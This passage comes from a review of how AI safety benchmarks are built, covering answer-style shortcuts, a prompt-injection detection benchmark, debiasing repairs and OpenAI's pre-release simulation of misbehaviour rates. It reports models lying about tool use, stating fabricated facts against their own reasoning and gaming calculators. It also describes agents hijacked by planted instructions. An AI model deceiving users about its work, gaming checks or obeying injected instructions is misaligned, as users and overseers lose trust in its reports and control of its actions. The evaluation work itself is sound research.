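### Six features on the binary version

The new version removed the odd-one-out cue, but the answers still differ in style. In September 2026, Namjoo and colleagues published an audit of its 790 answer pairs (27 of the original questions have no suitable incorrect answer). They described each of the 1,580 answers by six features: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much hedging it contains, its word count, its average word length, and how varied its vocabulary is. None of these features refers to any fact. A logistic regression using only the features, without the questions, labelled 68.9 percent of the answers correctly, with an AUC of 0.715.

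Most of the predictive power comes from negation. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6 percent of the false answers. Removing the count of negations lowers accuracy to 62.5 percent, and removing both negation features lowers the AUC to 0.592. Removing any other single feature changes accuracy by less than a point.

Namjoo and colleagues compare the classifier's 68.9 percent with a public leaderboard from May 2026, where the best TruthfulQA score was 66.9 percent, by the small model Granite 3.3 8B Instruct. By September the classifier was ahead of only 16 of the 18 listed models, so the claim that it beats the whole leaderboard holds only for May. Neither comparison is direct, because the leaderboard scores replies to questions while the classifier labels answers one at a time. The leaderboard may also omit the strongest models, since the benchmark's creators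 had already measured a score close to the human level for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the two-option version.

Negation may be a fair cue here, because the questions are about misconceptions and the truthful reply to a misconception is often "No". To test how well the cue works elsewhere, Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write two new sets of 131 pairs each and checked them by hand. One set covers similar misconceptions but reverses the style, so that the false answers contain the negations and hedges and the true ones are short, bare statements. The six-feature classifier got every pair in this set wrong. The other set contains ordinary factual questions written without regard to style, and the classifier scored 59.5 percent on it, a little better than guessing.

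The classifier was bound to fail on the reversed set, because the writing model had received a description of the six features. Namjoo and colleagues got more informative results from several richer classifiers, which they trained on the TruthfulQA answers using the internal representations of language models as input. The one based on Llama 3.2 3B scored 63.4 percent on the ordinary questions and 26.7 percent on the reversed ones. It could have used the meaning of the answers, but it had learned to rely a good deal on their style. A developer who trains a truthfulness detector on this benchmark could end up with one that does the same.

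### Length as a sign of hallucination

An even simpler rule solves much of HaluEval, a benchmark that tests whether a model can spot hallucinations, which are statements made up by a language model. Each item in its question-answering part shows background text, a question and a candidate answer. The researchers who examined TruthfulQA found that a rule labeling every answer longer than 27 characters as hallucinated is right 93.3 percent of the time.

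| Part of HaluEval | GPT-3.5 | Best rule based on length |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 62.6% | 93.3% |
| Dialogue | 72.4% | 82.6% |
| Summarisation | 58.5% | 67.4% |

They chose the cut-off that worked best on the same items, which inflates the rule's score, but only slightly because there is just one number to adjust. Namjoo and colleagues confirmed the result on held-out items, with an AUC of 0.973. Hallucinated answers in this part average 11.2 words, compared with 2.3 for genuine ones. GPT-3.5 scored much lower than the rule, so it was not making full use of length. A new detector that scored 90 percent on these items might be relying on length, so it would deserve no credit until someone had tested it on answers of equal length.

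A flaw like this spreads when other designers reuse the items. HaluBench took 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval's question-answering part, and the six features separate HaluBench's labels almost as well, with an AUC of 0.971. On MedHallu, a test of medical hallucinations, the same features reach 0.821 and length alone reaches 0.710, so equalising the lengths would leave other cues in place.

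### A shortcut that works on one kind of attack

A single average can hide which items a cue gives away. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) introduces a benchmark for detecting prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in content that an AI agent will read, such as an email or web page. In some of its 12,536 synthetic records of agents at work, the agent follows the planted instructions. In others, it resists them or there is no attack.

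As a check for shortcuts, Pinjari and Saint-Germain fitted a logistic regression on six crude features, including the number of steps, the number of suspicious words and whether the agent sent anything to an outside address. These are the results on the test set:

| Kind of attack | Records | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Full hijack: the agent serves the attacker from then on | 466 | 88.0% |
| Partial hijack: one or two harmful steps, then back to work | 231 | 8.2% |
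| Delayed execution: one harmful step among normal ones | 134 | 23.1% |
| All attacks | 831 | 55.4% |

The rule flags 10.5 percent of the harmless records, so it is less likely to flag a partial hijack than ordinary work. Its overall detection rate of 55.4 percent depends on the mix of attacks. The same rule would have caught 88 percent of attacks if the designers had collected only full hijacks, and about 40 percent if they had weighted the three kinds equally. The last two kinds of attack are therefore a better basis for comparing detectors on this benchmark, because crude rules fail on them.

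Pinjari and Saint-Germain's paper contains evidence against their conclusion that the benchmark can't be solved without analysing the sequence of steps. Each record names a fictional user, company and list of contacts, and in four of the five subject areas most of these invented settings occur with only one type of record. A program that looks up the setting in the training data and predicts the most common type for that setting classifies 86.1 percent of the test records correctly. From the published counts, the six-feature rule gets 73 percent right, and always answering "no attack" gets 56 percent. The lookup scores between 93 and 98 percent in the four affected areas and 48 percent in the fifth, email, where every setting occurs with all types of record.

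The crude features could not have revealed this leak, because they contain no names. Pinjari and Saint-Germain found it by asking how the records had been produced. They recommend replacing the names with placeholders or ensuring that no setting appears in both the training and the test data. Without one of these precautions, a high score on AgentDrift isn't evidence that a detector recognises attacks.

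Attempts to block one cue can also create another. AgentDrift includes harmless records full of alarming words, and 97 percent of them contain at least one word from the list of suspicious words, compared with 71 percent of the real attacks. This defeats detectors that search for such words. But three quarters of these harmless records also mention $5,000, which a detector could learn to treat as a sign that a record is harmless.

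A language model that reviewed the records was itself misled by the alarming words and rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 harmless records of this type. Human reviewers checked a sample of 1,200 records from the whole benchmark and judged 99.6 percent of the labels correct. Asking a language model whether the items look sound therefore can't replace an audit.

### Shortcuts when a low score is the goal

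Shortcuts make a system look better than it is on most benchmarks, but worse than it is when developers want it to fail. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts about dangerous biology from a model's training data to see whether it would stay ignorant of the subject. They tested this with WMDP-Bio, whose four-option questions about biological processes and laboratory methods serve as a harmless stand-in for knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

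Guessing scores 25 percent on such questions, and O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered comparison model only until it reached 50 percent, so the whole effect of filtering has to show up within 25 points. Suppose a model that knew nothing about the subject could score 35 percent by using test-taking tricks. It would appear to have kept 40 percent of the comparison model's advantage over guessing, and the developers might wrongly conclude that the filter had failed.

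Shortcuts could also hide a real difference between two safeguards, because neither could lower the score below what shortcuts alone achieve. O'Brien and colleagues therefore prepared two more versions of the test. One is a subset of multiple-choice questions meant to be more robust to shortcuts. The other is a cloze subset, in which the model completes a text instead of choosing from a list.

### Whether success without the question is a flaw

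The six-feature classifier can only use style, but a modern language model can use much more, so its success when it sees only the options is harder to interpret. Namjoo and colleagues cite a 4-billion-parameter model that reached 83 percent on the two-option TruthfulQA after training on the options alone, well above the six-feature classifier's 68.9 percent. They suggest that the signal in pairs like these comes largely from knowledge of the world.

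Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, argue that answering correctly from the options alone often takes skill. They gave 12 language models the options from 1,000 questions in each of three benchmarks, with and without the question. Without the question, all the models still did better than guessing, and GPT-5 reached 55.7 percent on ARC's science questions. Letting the models reason before they answered improved scores with the question in most of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark (the paper gives both 25 and 27), but it improved scores without the question in only 15.

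To see how the models answered without seeing the question, one of the researchers sorted 180 written chains of reasoning from ARC by strategy. Some relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out statements that were false regardless of the question, or inferred the question from the answer choices. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real one in 83 percent of the cases it answered correctly and 9 percent of those it answered incorrectly. Inferring a question from its answer choices and then solving it takes some knowledge of the subject.

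This evidence has weaknesses. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, although the reasoning passed three standard checks, including one for whether it mentioned hints the researchers had planted. A model that picks the right option for a bad reason and then invents a question to fit it will also often produce a question that resembles the real one, because both have the same answer. Finally, the researchers can't rule out that the model saw the items in training and remembered them.

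Changing the suspected cue gives more direct evidence. One ARC question asks what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, with a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle as the options. Shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model picked the bottle. One example proves little about a whole benchmark, but a designer can repeat the experiment on any suspicious item.

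*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turned the argument into an automatic test. Three language models see only each item's options, guess the question, and choose an answer by majority vote. Another model judges whether the guessed question means the same as the real one. The tool flags an item only if the models found the right answer but guessed the wrong question. On TruthfulQA, the models solved 83 percent of the items from the options alone, but the tool flagged 6 percent. It flagged more than a fifth of SocialIQA, a test of social common sense, and 31 percent of HellaSwag, the test of plausible continuations.

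The judge agreed with human annotators on 82 percent of 271 items, while a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed on 64 percent. This is evidence that the judge can compare two questions, but it does not show that a model that guesses the wrong question relied on a shallow shortcut. A model that recognises "water cannot be turned into wine" as true has used knowledge even if it guesses the wrong question, and a model that follows a stylistic cue may still guess the right one.

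The flagged items also had little effect on results when ten models were given the full questions. Average accuracy was 77 percent on both flagged and unflagged items, and removing the flagged ones did not change the ranking of the models. On TruthfulQA the models scored 60 percent on flagged items and 78 percent on unflagged ones, whereas one would expect higher scores on the flagged items if cues were inflating the results.

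A different objection to multiple-choice tests does not depend on whether the models are being clever or shallow. People who use an assistant rarely supply a list of options. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, cite an analysis of shared ChatGPT conversations in which only 7.2 percent of the tasks resembled multiple-choice questions. They tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks to measure how much the options help. With $k$ options, a model that answers a share $A_{\text{free}}$ of the questions correctly without them, and guesses at the rest, should score $A_{\text{free}} + (1 - A_{\text{free}})/k$ when it has them. Exploitation is whatever it scores beyond that:

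$$E = A_{\text{options}} - \left(A_{\text{free}} + \frac{1 - A_{\text{free}}}{k}\right)$$

A model that answers 60 percent of questions correctly without options should reach 70 percent with four options by guessing on the rest. If it scores 90 percent, the excess, $E$, is 20 points. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before they reasoned, and guessing explained only part of the gap. Reasoning models worked out a nearly correct answer and then chose the closest option in just 23 percent or so of the cases in which they succeeded only with the options.

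The size of these gaps is uncertain because a program graded the free answers by strict rules. It marked correct answers in an unexpected form as wrong, which lowers $A_{\text{free}}$ and raises $E$. The direction of the gaps is more certain. When Raman and colleagues used "none of the above" to replace the correct option in some questions and one wrong option in the others, the advantage of reasoning models on options alone shrank from 12.6 to 5.3 points. Writing harder wrong options reduced exploitation less reliably. MMLU-Pro, a version of the exam-style benchmark MMLU with ten options instead of four, was harder for most models to exploit than the original, but easier for two.

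Results on PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physical sense, depend heavily on the choice of probe. The six surface features barely separate its right answers from its wrong ones (AUC 0.509), yet all but one of the reasoning models in Raman and colleagues' study scored above 80 percent without the question. Perhaps many of the wrong answers describe something that obviously wouldn't work, and spotting that takes physical sense. If so, the items measure whether a model can recognise a bad plan next to a better one, which is less than a user needs from an assistant that has to come up with the plan itself.

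How much it matters that a model can infer the question from the options depends on what a safety benchmark is meant to show. If designers want to know whether a model has certain knowledge, a correct answer reached this way is still evidence that it does. But they need a free reply to find out whether an assistant will tell a worried parent the truth unprompted. Raman and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores remain a good guide to free answers if a model does all its reasoning before it sees the options and then picks one immediately. Many current models reason every time they respond, so they will reason again once they see the options. For these models, the answer to score is the one they gave before the options appeared.

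## Repairing an item set that shortcuts can solve

Designers who find a shortcut in an item set can discard or rewrite items, or collect new ones. Every repair that lowers the shortcut's score also changes which situations the benchmark represents, and some of these changes are impossible to undo.

### Balancing the answers within each value of a cue

Suppose a benchmark asks a model to sort 100 prompts into safe and unsafe, with 50 of each. The word "kill" appears in 40 of the unsafe prompts and 10 of the safe ones. The rule "unsafe if the prompt contains 'kill'" is right about those 40 unsafe prompts and about the 40 safe prompts without the word, so it scores 80 percent.

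To remove the shortcut, the designers keep all 20 prompts that break the rule. Then, among the prompts with the word and among those without it, they draw as many that follow the rule as break it. The last column, used later, gives the expected accuracy of an imaginary model.

| Group | Original items | Items kept | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, with "kill" | 40 | 10 | 95% |
| Safe, with "kill" | 10 | 10 | 50% |
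| Unsafe, without "kill" | 10 | 10 | 60% |
| Safe, without "kill" | 40 | 10 | 98% |
| Total | 100 | 40 | |

The rule now gets 20 of 40 prompts right, or 50 percent, but the set has lost 60 items. Without the separate draws, the designers could have kept the 20 exceptions and 20 unsafe prompts with "kill". The rule would still have scored 50 percent, but always answering "unsafe" would have scored 75 percent.

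For items with two possible answers, balancing against a rule that solves a fraction $c$ of $n$ items leaves at most $2(1-c)n$ of them, so a more accurate rule leaves fewer items. Balancing against the length rule that solves 93.3 percent of HaluEval's question-answering items would leave about 13 in every 100.

Designers can keep every item by giving each of the 80 rule-following prompts a weight of one quarter. The rule still scores 50 percent, and the weighted average is about as precise as one from 64 equally weighted items, compared with 40 after subsampling. They could also write 30 more safe prompts with "kill" and 30 more unsafe ones without it, for a total of 160 balanced items.

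This is manageable for one cue. But six yes-or-no cues have 64 combinations, and in a small benchmark many of those will contain no items or only items with the same answer.

### Writing matched pairs

In a matched pair, two items differ only in the detail that should change the answer. XSTest, for example, pairs a question about killing a Python process with one about killing a person. A rule that uses only what the two items share gives both the same answer, so it gets exactly one right. It scores 50 percent if items are graded separately and 0 percent if a pair counts only when both answers are right. Random guessing between two answers passes a quarter of the pairs.

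The main burden is checking that each rewritten item's label is still correct. Namjoo and colleagues built TruthfulQA-style pairs with reversed cues, in which the false answers had to contain negations. In a pilot, the language model that wrote the pairs sometimes negated the misconception itself. For example, a "false" answer saying that ostriches don't bury their heads in the sand would be true. Of 240 generated pairs, 131 passed the automatic and human checks. Another language model flagged 40 of those because the restyled false answer differed slightly in meaning from the plain version.

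Editing can also introduce a new cue. If the designers make every unsafe version by adding a person to a harmless question, any mention of a person will predict the answer. They therefore need to repeat the audit on the finished pairs.

Designers can sometimes delete a cue from every item without writing new items. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, describes a study by Watson and colleagues of 33,158 British employment tribunal claims. Some of the texts contained language that revealed the outcome the models were supposed to predict. Performance fell negligibly when the researchers removed that language, so the texts must have contained other useful information. This approach works only when designers can identify the cue and remove it without changing the right answer.

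### Drawing harder wrong options

In multiple-choice tests, the obvious repair is to make the wrong options resemble the right ones, as the historical negatives did in link prediction. That is harder when someone has to write the options. Ovcharov studied the questions Ukraine publishes for testing candidates for appeal court judgeships. One question is what a child under 14 may do independently. The right option is to "perform minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one replaces "minor" with "various". Only the right option matches the wording of the civil code, so someone who knows the code could pick it without seeing the question.

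When Ovcharov had the wrong options rewritten, accuracy with the question hidden fell to 16.8 percent, well below the 25 percent expected from guessing. A score below chance means the rewritten wrong options were now more attractive than the right ones, which is also a cue. Avoiding the model's favourite and guessing among the other three would score about 28 percent.

Balepur and colleagues found other side effects in MMLU-Pro, whose designers used language models to write additional wrong options. Accuracy fell, as intended, but some of the new options were implausible and some items now had more than one correct answer. Such ambiguous items lower a model's score without better testing what it knows.

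Changing the format can work better. LEXam, a benchmark made from law exams, has four-choice items with options such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question. Ovcharov found that models shown only these options scored no better than chance, because the options contain no legal content to recognise.

### Removing pairs with Audit-Prune

Removing items is attractive because it requires no new text and therefore no new labels to check. Namjoo and colleagues developed an algorithm for it, Audit-Prune, and applied it to the two-option version of TruthfulQA. It uses the six surface features from their audit and works in five steps:

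1. Fit the six-feature classifier to the pairs still in the set, and measure its AUC by cross-validation, so that it never scores a pair it learned from.
2. Score each pair by how strongly it reinforces the stylistic difference that the classifier uses.
3. Remove the pair with the highest score.
4. Refit the classifier and rescore the remaining pairs, then remove another, until the AUC is no higher than a chosen threshold.
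5. Go back through the removed pairs and restore any whose return keeps the AUC within the threshold. Repeat until no more can return.

The score of pair $i$ in the second step is

$$b_i = \sum_{f=1}^{6} |\beta_f|\,|\Delta z_{i,f}|\;\mathbf{1}\{\Delta z_{i,f}\cdot\overline{\Delta z}_f > 0\}$$

Here $\Delta z_{i,f}$ is the difference between the true and the false answer on feature $f$, in standard deviations, and $\overline{\Delta z}_f$ is its average over the set. The weight $\beta_f$ measures how much the classifier relies on the feature. The last factor is 1 if the pair differs in the same direction as the average pair and 0 otherwise. A pair whose true answer contains more negations than its false one therefore scores high, and a pair with the opposite pattern scores 0 on that feature.

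With a threshold of 0.53, the algorithm removed 403 of the 790 pairs and then restored 89. The remaining 476 pairs form a new benchmark, TruthfulQA-476. The classifier's AUC fell from 0.715 to 0.528 and its accuracy from 68.9 to 52.2 percent. These figures make the new benchmark look slightly better than it is, because the algorithm chose the pairs to make the AUC low.

Refitting after every removal was essential. When Namjoo and colleagues scored all the pairs once and removed them in that fixed order, the AUC never fell below 0.583. This is probably because removing the pairs with strong negation cues makes other features matter more, and a fixed order can't adjust to that. Even the full algorithm is not optimal. It kept 536 pairs at a threshold of 0.56 but only 497 at 0.57, although a looser threshold should allow more pairs to stay.

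The repair changed the ranking of models only a little. Across 14 open models, the rank correlation between scores on the 476 pairs and on all 790 was 0.915. For 50 random subsets of the same size, the correlation with the full set averaged 0.961, and it fell below 0.915 in 8 percent of them. The largest of these models has 14 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the strongest systems. A high correlation is weak evidence that the repair worked, because leaving the shortcuts in place would have preserved the ranking even better.

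The losses were uneven across subjects. The new benchmark retains 78 of 100 pairs in the general "Misconceptions" category, but only 6 of 22 about superstitions, 3 of 16 about nutrition and 1 of 10 about politics. The word "nothing" may explain some of the superstition losses, because it occurs in 61 true answers and no false ones, and it is a natural reply to a question about what happens if you break a mirror. Namjoo and colleagues describe the pruning as broad because all 37 categories kept at least one pair, but three pairs show very little about whether a model repeats myths about food.

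### Testing the repair on reversed cues

To check whether the repair reduces reliance on style, Namjoo and colleagues retrained their nine classifiers based on language models, first on random sets of 476 pairs and then on TruthfulQA-476. They then repeated the test on the 131 pairs with reversed cues. Five of the nine did significantly better after training on TruthfulQA-476 than after training on the full set. The table gives their accuracy on the reversed pairs.

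| Classifier based on | All 790 pairs | Random 476 | TruthfulQA-476 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.7% | 24.2% | 45.0% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 42.7% | 40.4% | 63.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 33.2% | 58.0% |
| BGE-large | 34.4% | 34.7% | 45.8% |
| ModernBERT-base | 61.8% | 45.6% | 73.3% |
| Six surface features only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The random sets rule out the smaller number of pairs as the explanation. None of the nine classifiers changed significantly on the 131 ordinary factual questions. But two of the five in the table still scored below 50 percent on the reversed pairs, so they probably still relied on style. The six-feature classifier still got every reversed pair wrong, because the faint pattern left in TruthfulQA-476 runs in the same direction as before and the reversed pairs are extreme.

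Audit-Prune can remove only what its six features measure. It would miss a word that appears mostly in true answers but doesn't affect negation, hedging, length or variety of vocabulary. TruthfulQA-476 may therefore still contain shortcuts despite its low AUC. Audit-Prune also left a lower AUC than AFLite, an older filter described below (0.528 versus 0.603 at the same size), but the test used the same six features that Audit-Prune targets, so the advantage may not hold for other shortcuts.

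One alternative is to use a model to find the cues. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a text-only language model on four fifths of a benchmark's questions and tested it on the rest, repeating this with a different fifth held out each time until it had answered every question. On VSI-Bench, which tests spatial understanding of videos, this training raised the model's score from 24.7 to 42.7 percent, although it never saw a video. It could have learned, for example, that the answer to more than half of the counting questions is 2.

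Brown and colleagues then removed 54 percent of the VSI-Bench questions with hand-written filters. The score of a video model trained on similar questions fell from 44.7 to 32.0 percent without the video, and from 57.1 to 48.7 percent with it. The model's gain from watching the video therefore grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gain at 12.4 points, so the increase came from which questions the filters removed. An automatic version of the pruning raised the gain less, to between 14.1 and 14.7 points.

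The filters also removed 85.7 percent of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3 percent of the easy ones. Because of such changes in the mix of questions, Brown and colleagues released the filtered set as a separate benchmark and advise against using it as a direct replacement for the original.

### Adversarial selection and its bias

Adversarial selection removes items according to whether a model gets them right, so designers don't need to identify the cue. *WinoGrande (2019)* introduced AFLite, a widely used algorithm for this. Researchers train a language model on a small part of the data and use it to convert each remaining item into a list of numbers. They then fit many simple classifiers to random portions of these items and record how often classifiers that weren't trained on an item predict its answer correctly. They remove the most predictable items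 and repeat the process.

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues applied AFLite to SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020). The filter kept 182,000 of the 550,000 pairs, and model accuracy fell from 92 to 62 percent. They argue that large datasets reward performance on common cases at the expense of rare ones, and that filtering corrects this. They also report that human performance on the filtered items remained high.

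A model used to filter items is at a disadvantage on the items that remain. Suppose models A and B each pass 800 of 1,000 items, and 100 of their 200 failures are on the same items. If the designers keep only the 200 items that A failed, A scores 0 and B scores 50 percent, although they did equally well on the full set. Keeping every item that either model failed leaves 300 items and puts both at 33 percent. But a third model that also passes 80 percent of the full set, with failures unrelated to theirs, would score about 80 percent on those 300 items. Using more models in the filter spreads the disadvantage among them but doesn't remove it.

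Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this effect with 18 language models. They filtered four test sets with AFLite, basing the filter on each model in turn. Almost every model fell several places in the ranking when the filter was based on it, and none rose. The order of the other models also depended on which model the filter was based on. On one set of sentence pairs, most models scored between 80 and 90 percent before filtering, and none scored above 45 percent after filtering with the strongest model. Some of these changes in rank are probably noise, because a few items can change the order when the scores are close.

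Phang and colleagues also found that stronger filters kept more items on which human annotators had disagreed. Those items may be hard, ambiguous or mislabelled, so a fall in scores after filtering does not prove that a model had relied on shortcuts. The researchers recommend testing many different models and not using the filtering model's own score to judge the set's difficulty.

Ovcharov repeated the experiment with current models on the Ukrainian judges' exam. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered each of 11,990 items eight times with the question hidden and the options in random order. Ovcharov removed the items it got right at least five times, which guessing would achieve for fewer than 3 percent of items, and nine more that had too few readable replies, leaving 8,128. The table shows accuracy on the kept and removed items, with and without the question. Figures outside the first column come from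 samples of up to 400 kept and 200 removed items.

| Model | Kept, question hidden | Removed, question hidden | Kept, question shown | Removed, question shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.4% | 80.0% | 57.5% | 80.5% |
| Nova Pro | 23.2% | 64.5% | 58.0% | 73.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.7% | 66.5% | 66.8% | 84.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 73.0% | 74.0% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 78.9% | 95.8% | 96.0% |

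The filter had worked as measured by Haiku's score, but GPT-5.6 still answered more than half of the kept items correctly without seeing the question. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from a third company, reached 49.3 percent. Ovcharov checked whether memorisation of the published exam explained such scores and found no evidence that it did. A set filtered against an older model may therefore still contain many shortcuts that newer models can use.

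The filter also distorts comparisons between models. With the question shown, GPT-5.6 leads Haiku by 15.5 points on the removed items and 38.3 points on the kept ones. Bias against Haiku explains only part of this difference, since three other models lost more than Haiku did. Models whose guesses resembled Haiku's tended to lose more when the question was hidden, with a correlation of 0.58 after excluding a model that nearly always answered A.

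### Removing shortcuts or representing use

A repaired set can test whether a model can draw a distinction, but its average score doesn't measure how often the model behaves well in use. The imaginary model in the "kill" example would score 88 percent on the original 100 prompts and 76 percent on the balanced 40. If the original prompts were a random sample of real requests, 88 percent estimates how often the model classifies requests correctly in use. The 76 percent applies to a population in which "kill" is equally common in safe and unsafe requests.

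The lower figure highlights a real weakness, since the model misjudges half of the harmless prompts that contain the word. But those ten prompts were already in the original set, so discarding 60 others added no information about them. Separate results for the four groups would have shown the same weakness, and only new prompts in the rare groups would measure it more precisely.

Designers can recover the original rate from the repaired score after some repairs but not others. In the balanced set, each rule-following prompt had a 1 in 4 chance of staying and each exception was certain to stay, so weights of 4 and 1 bring the expected average back to 88 percent. After Audit-Prune or adversarial selection, the removed items have no chance of appearing, and no weights can make up for them. Matched pairs and rewritten options don't come from any population of real requests. Designers who prune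 can still keep the removed items in a separate file, as Ovcharov did by releasing the full exam alongside the filtered one.

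## Sampling from real use to estimate how often a model misbehaves

A developer about to release a model needs to know how often it will misbehave once people use it. Estimating that rate requires proportional sampling from real use; matched pairs and pruned item sets can't provide it. The most developed example is deployment simulation, which OpenAI announced in June 2026. OpenAI's researchers take conversations that users had with the current model, have the new model write the next reply, and count how often that reply breaks a rule.

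### The five steps and the traffic they cover

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
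3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Fix a grading instruction for each kind of misbehaviour and have a language model apply it to every reply. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
5. After release, grade real replies with the same instructions and compare the two rates.

Each item is a conversation so far plus a grading instruction. Every eligible message is equally likely to be sampled, so the share of sampled replies that show misbehaviour needs no weighting. The rates look small because they are measured per reply. If a behaviour occurs at random in 35 of every 100,000 replies, someone who receives 1,000 replies a year has about a 30 percent chance of encountering it at least once that year.

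The new model writes only one reply per conversation, so the forecast can miss failures that build up as a user reacts to its replies. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

Eligible conversations come only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample also excludes Temporary Chats, OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, API traffic, the coding agent Codex, and every conversation with an attached file. People may well choose a temporary chat to discuss something sensitive, in which case the forecasts would miss some of the conversations where a bad reply does the most harm.

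### Forecast and observed rates

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the deployed "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they reply. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern forbidden or harmful content, such as harassment, and nine concern conduct, such as lying about using tools. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies.

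The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release, and revised them on 20 April after improving their software. By then the model was in use, but nobody on the team had looked at the real rates.

Across the 60 combinations of category and model, forecast and observed rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 5 to 10 counts as much as one from 100 to 200. OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of 1.5-fold. For a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, an error of that size would mean a forecast of about 15 if too high or 6.7 if too low.

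These are some results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies. "Fabricated facts" means the model stated something as true although its own reasoning indicated otherwise.

| Behaviour | Forecast | Observed | Previous model, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
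| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 17.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |

The high correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every model, so any forecast that gets this rough order right will correlate strongly with the outcome. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates. Both have a median error of about 1.5-fold.

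### Predicting that nothing will change

A simple frequency baseline predicts that the new model will misbehave at the same rates as the old one, which requires no access to the new model. Williams and colleagues call this the previous-rate baseline, and their main registered hypothesis was that their simulation would beat it. The simulation scored better than the baseline in 11 of the 20 categories, but its mean error was not lower (p = 0.66).

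The measure behind that test matters. It was the negative log-likelihood, which penalises a forecast for making the observed counts improbable. For small rates, a forecast $p$ of an observed rate $q$ incurs an excess loss per reply of approximately

$$L \approx q \ln\frac{q}{p} - q + p$$

This measure is zero when the forecast is exact. The 21-fold error on calculator hacking counts as about 0.73 per thousand replies, while the 2.5-fold error on fabricated facts counts as about 1.05 because that behaviour is much more common. A 3.5-fold error on extremism counts as only 0.025. The measure therefore gives most weight to common behaviours, however mild they are.

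Three categories largely decide the result. The simulation did much worse than the baseline on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, and much better on lying about tools. Because the result depends on so few categories, the test doesn't show that the baseline is the better method, but the simulation did not clearly beat it at any stage either. The original March forecasts gave p = 0.64. The April forecasts seemed to do better, with p = 0.20, until the researchers noticed that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. The mistake had made the baseline look worse than it was, and they corrected it even though this weakened the case for their own method.

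The baseline's error in each category is exactly the amount by which that category's rate changed, so it is hard to beat where rates change little. The simulation has some error even when nothing changes. In the 9 of 20 categories where the rate moved by a factor of less than 1.5, the simulation was closer than the baseline in only 3. It was closer in 8 of the other 11. A simulation like this is more accurate than the baseline when the new model's behaviour changes by more than the simulation's own error.

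Selecting those 11 categories afterwards favours the simulation, since they are by definition the ones where the baseline was wrong by a factor of at least 1.5. Before a release, nobody knows which categories they will be. Still, the baseline can never predict a change, whereas the simulation forecast a rate of 198.2 for lying about tools, which tripled from 65.0 to 206.8. A developer would want to know about such an increase in advance, even if some of the simulation's other estimates were worse.

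Comparing a simulation of the new model with one of the old model can reduce the simulation's own error, because a bias that affects both cancels out. The simulated harassment rate was 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, which suggests almost no change. Scaling GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 by the ratio of the simulated rates gives 54.4, much closer to the observed 63.4 than the direct forecast. But the same correction improves the forecast in only four of the nine categories with published figures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a later family of models, uses such comparisons to predict changes in rates for that family's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol.

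Changes in misbehaviour rates over time also make both kinds of forecast harder. Williams and colleagues found that the rates often varied more within a single deployment than between successive models. Some of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made to its instructions for the models during those months. Williams and colleagues suspect that sampling only the most recent conversations would have worked better than sampling the whole period, as they did.

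### Comparison with deliberately difficult prompts

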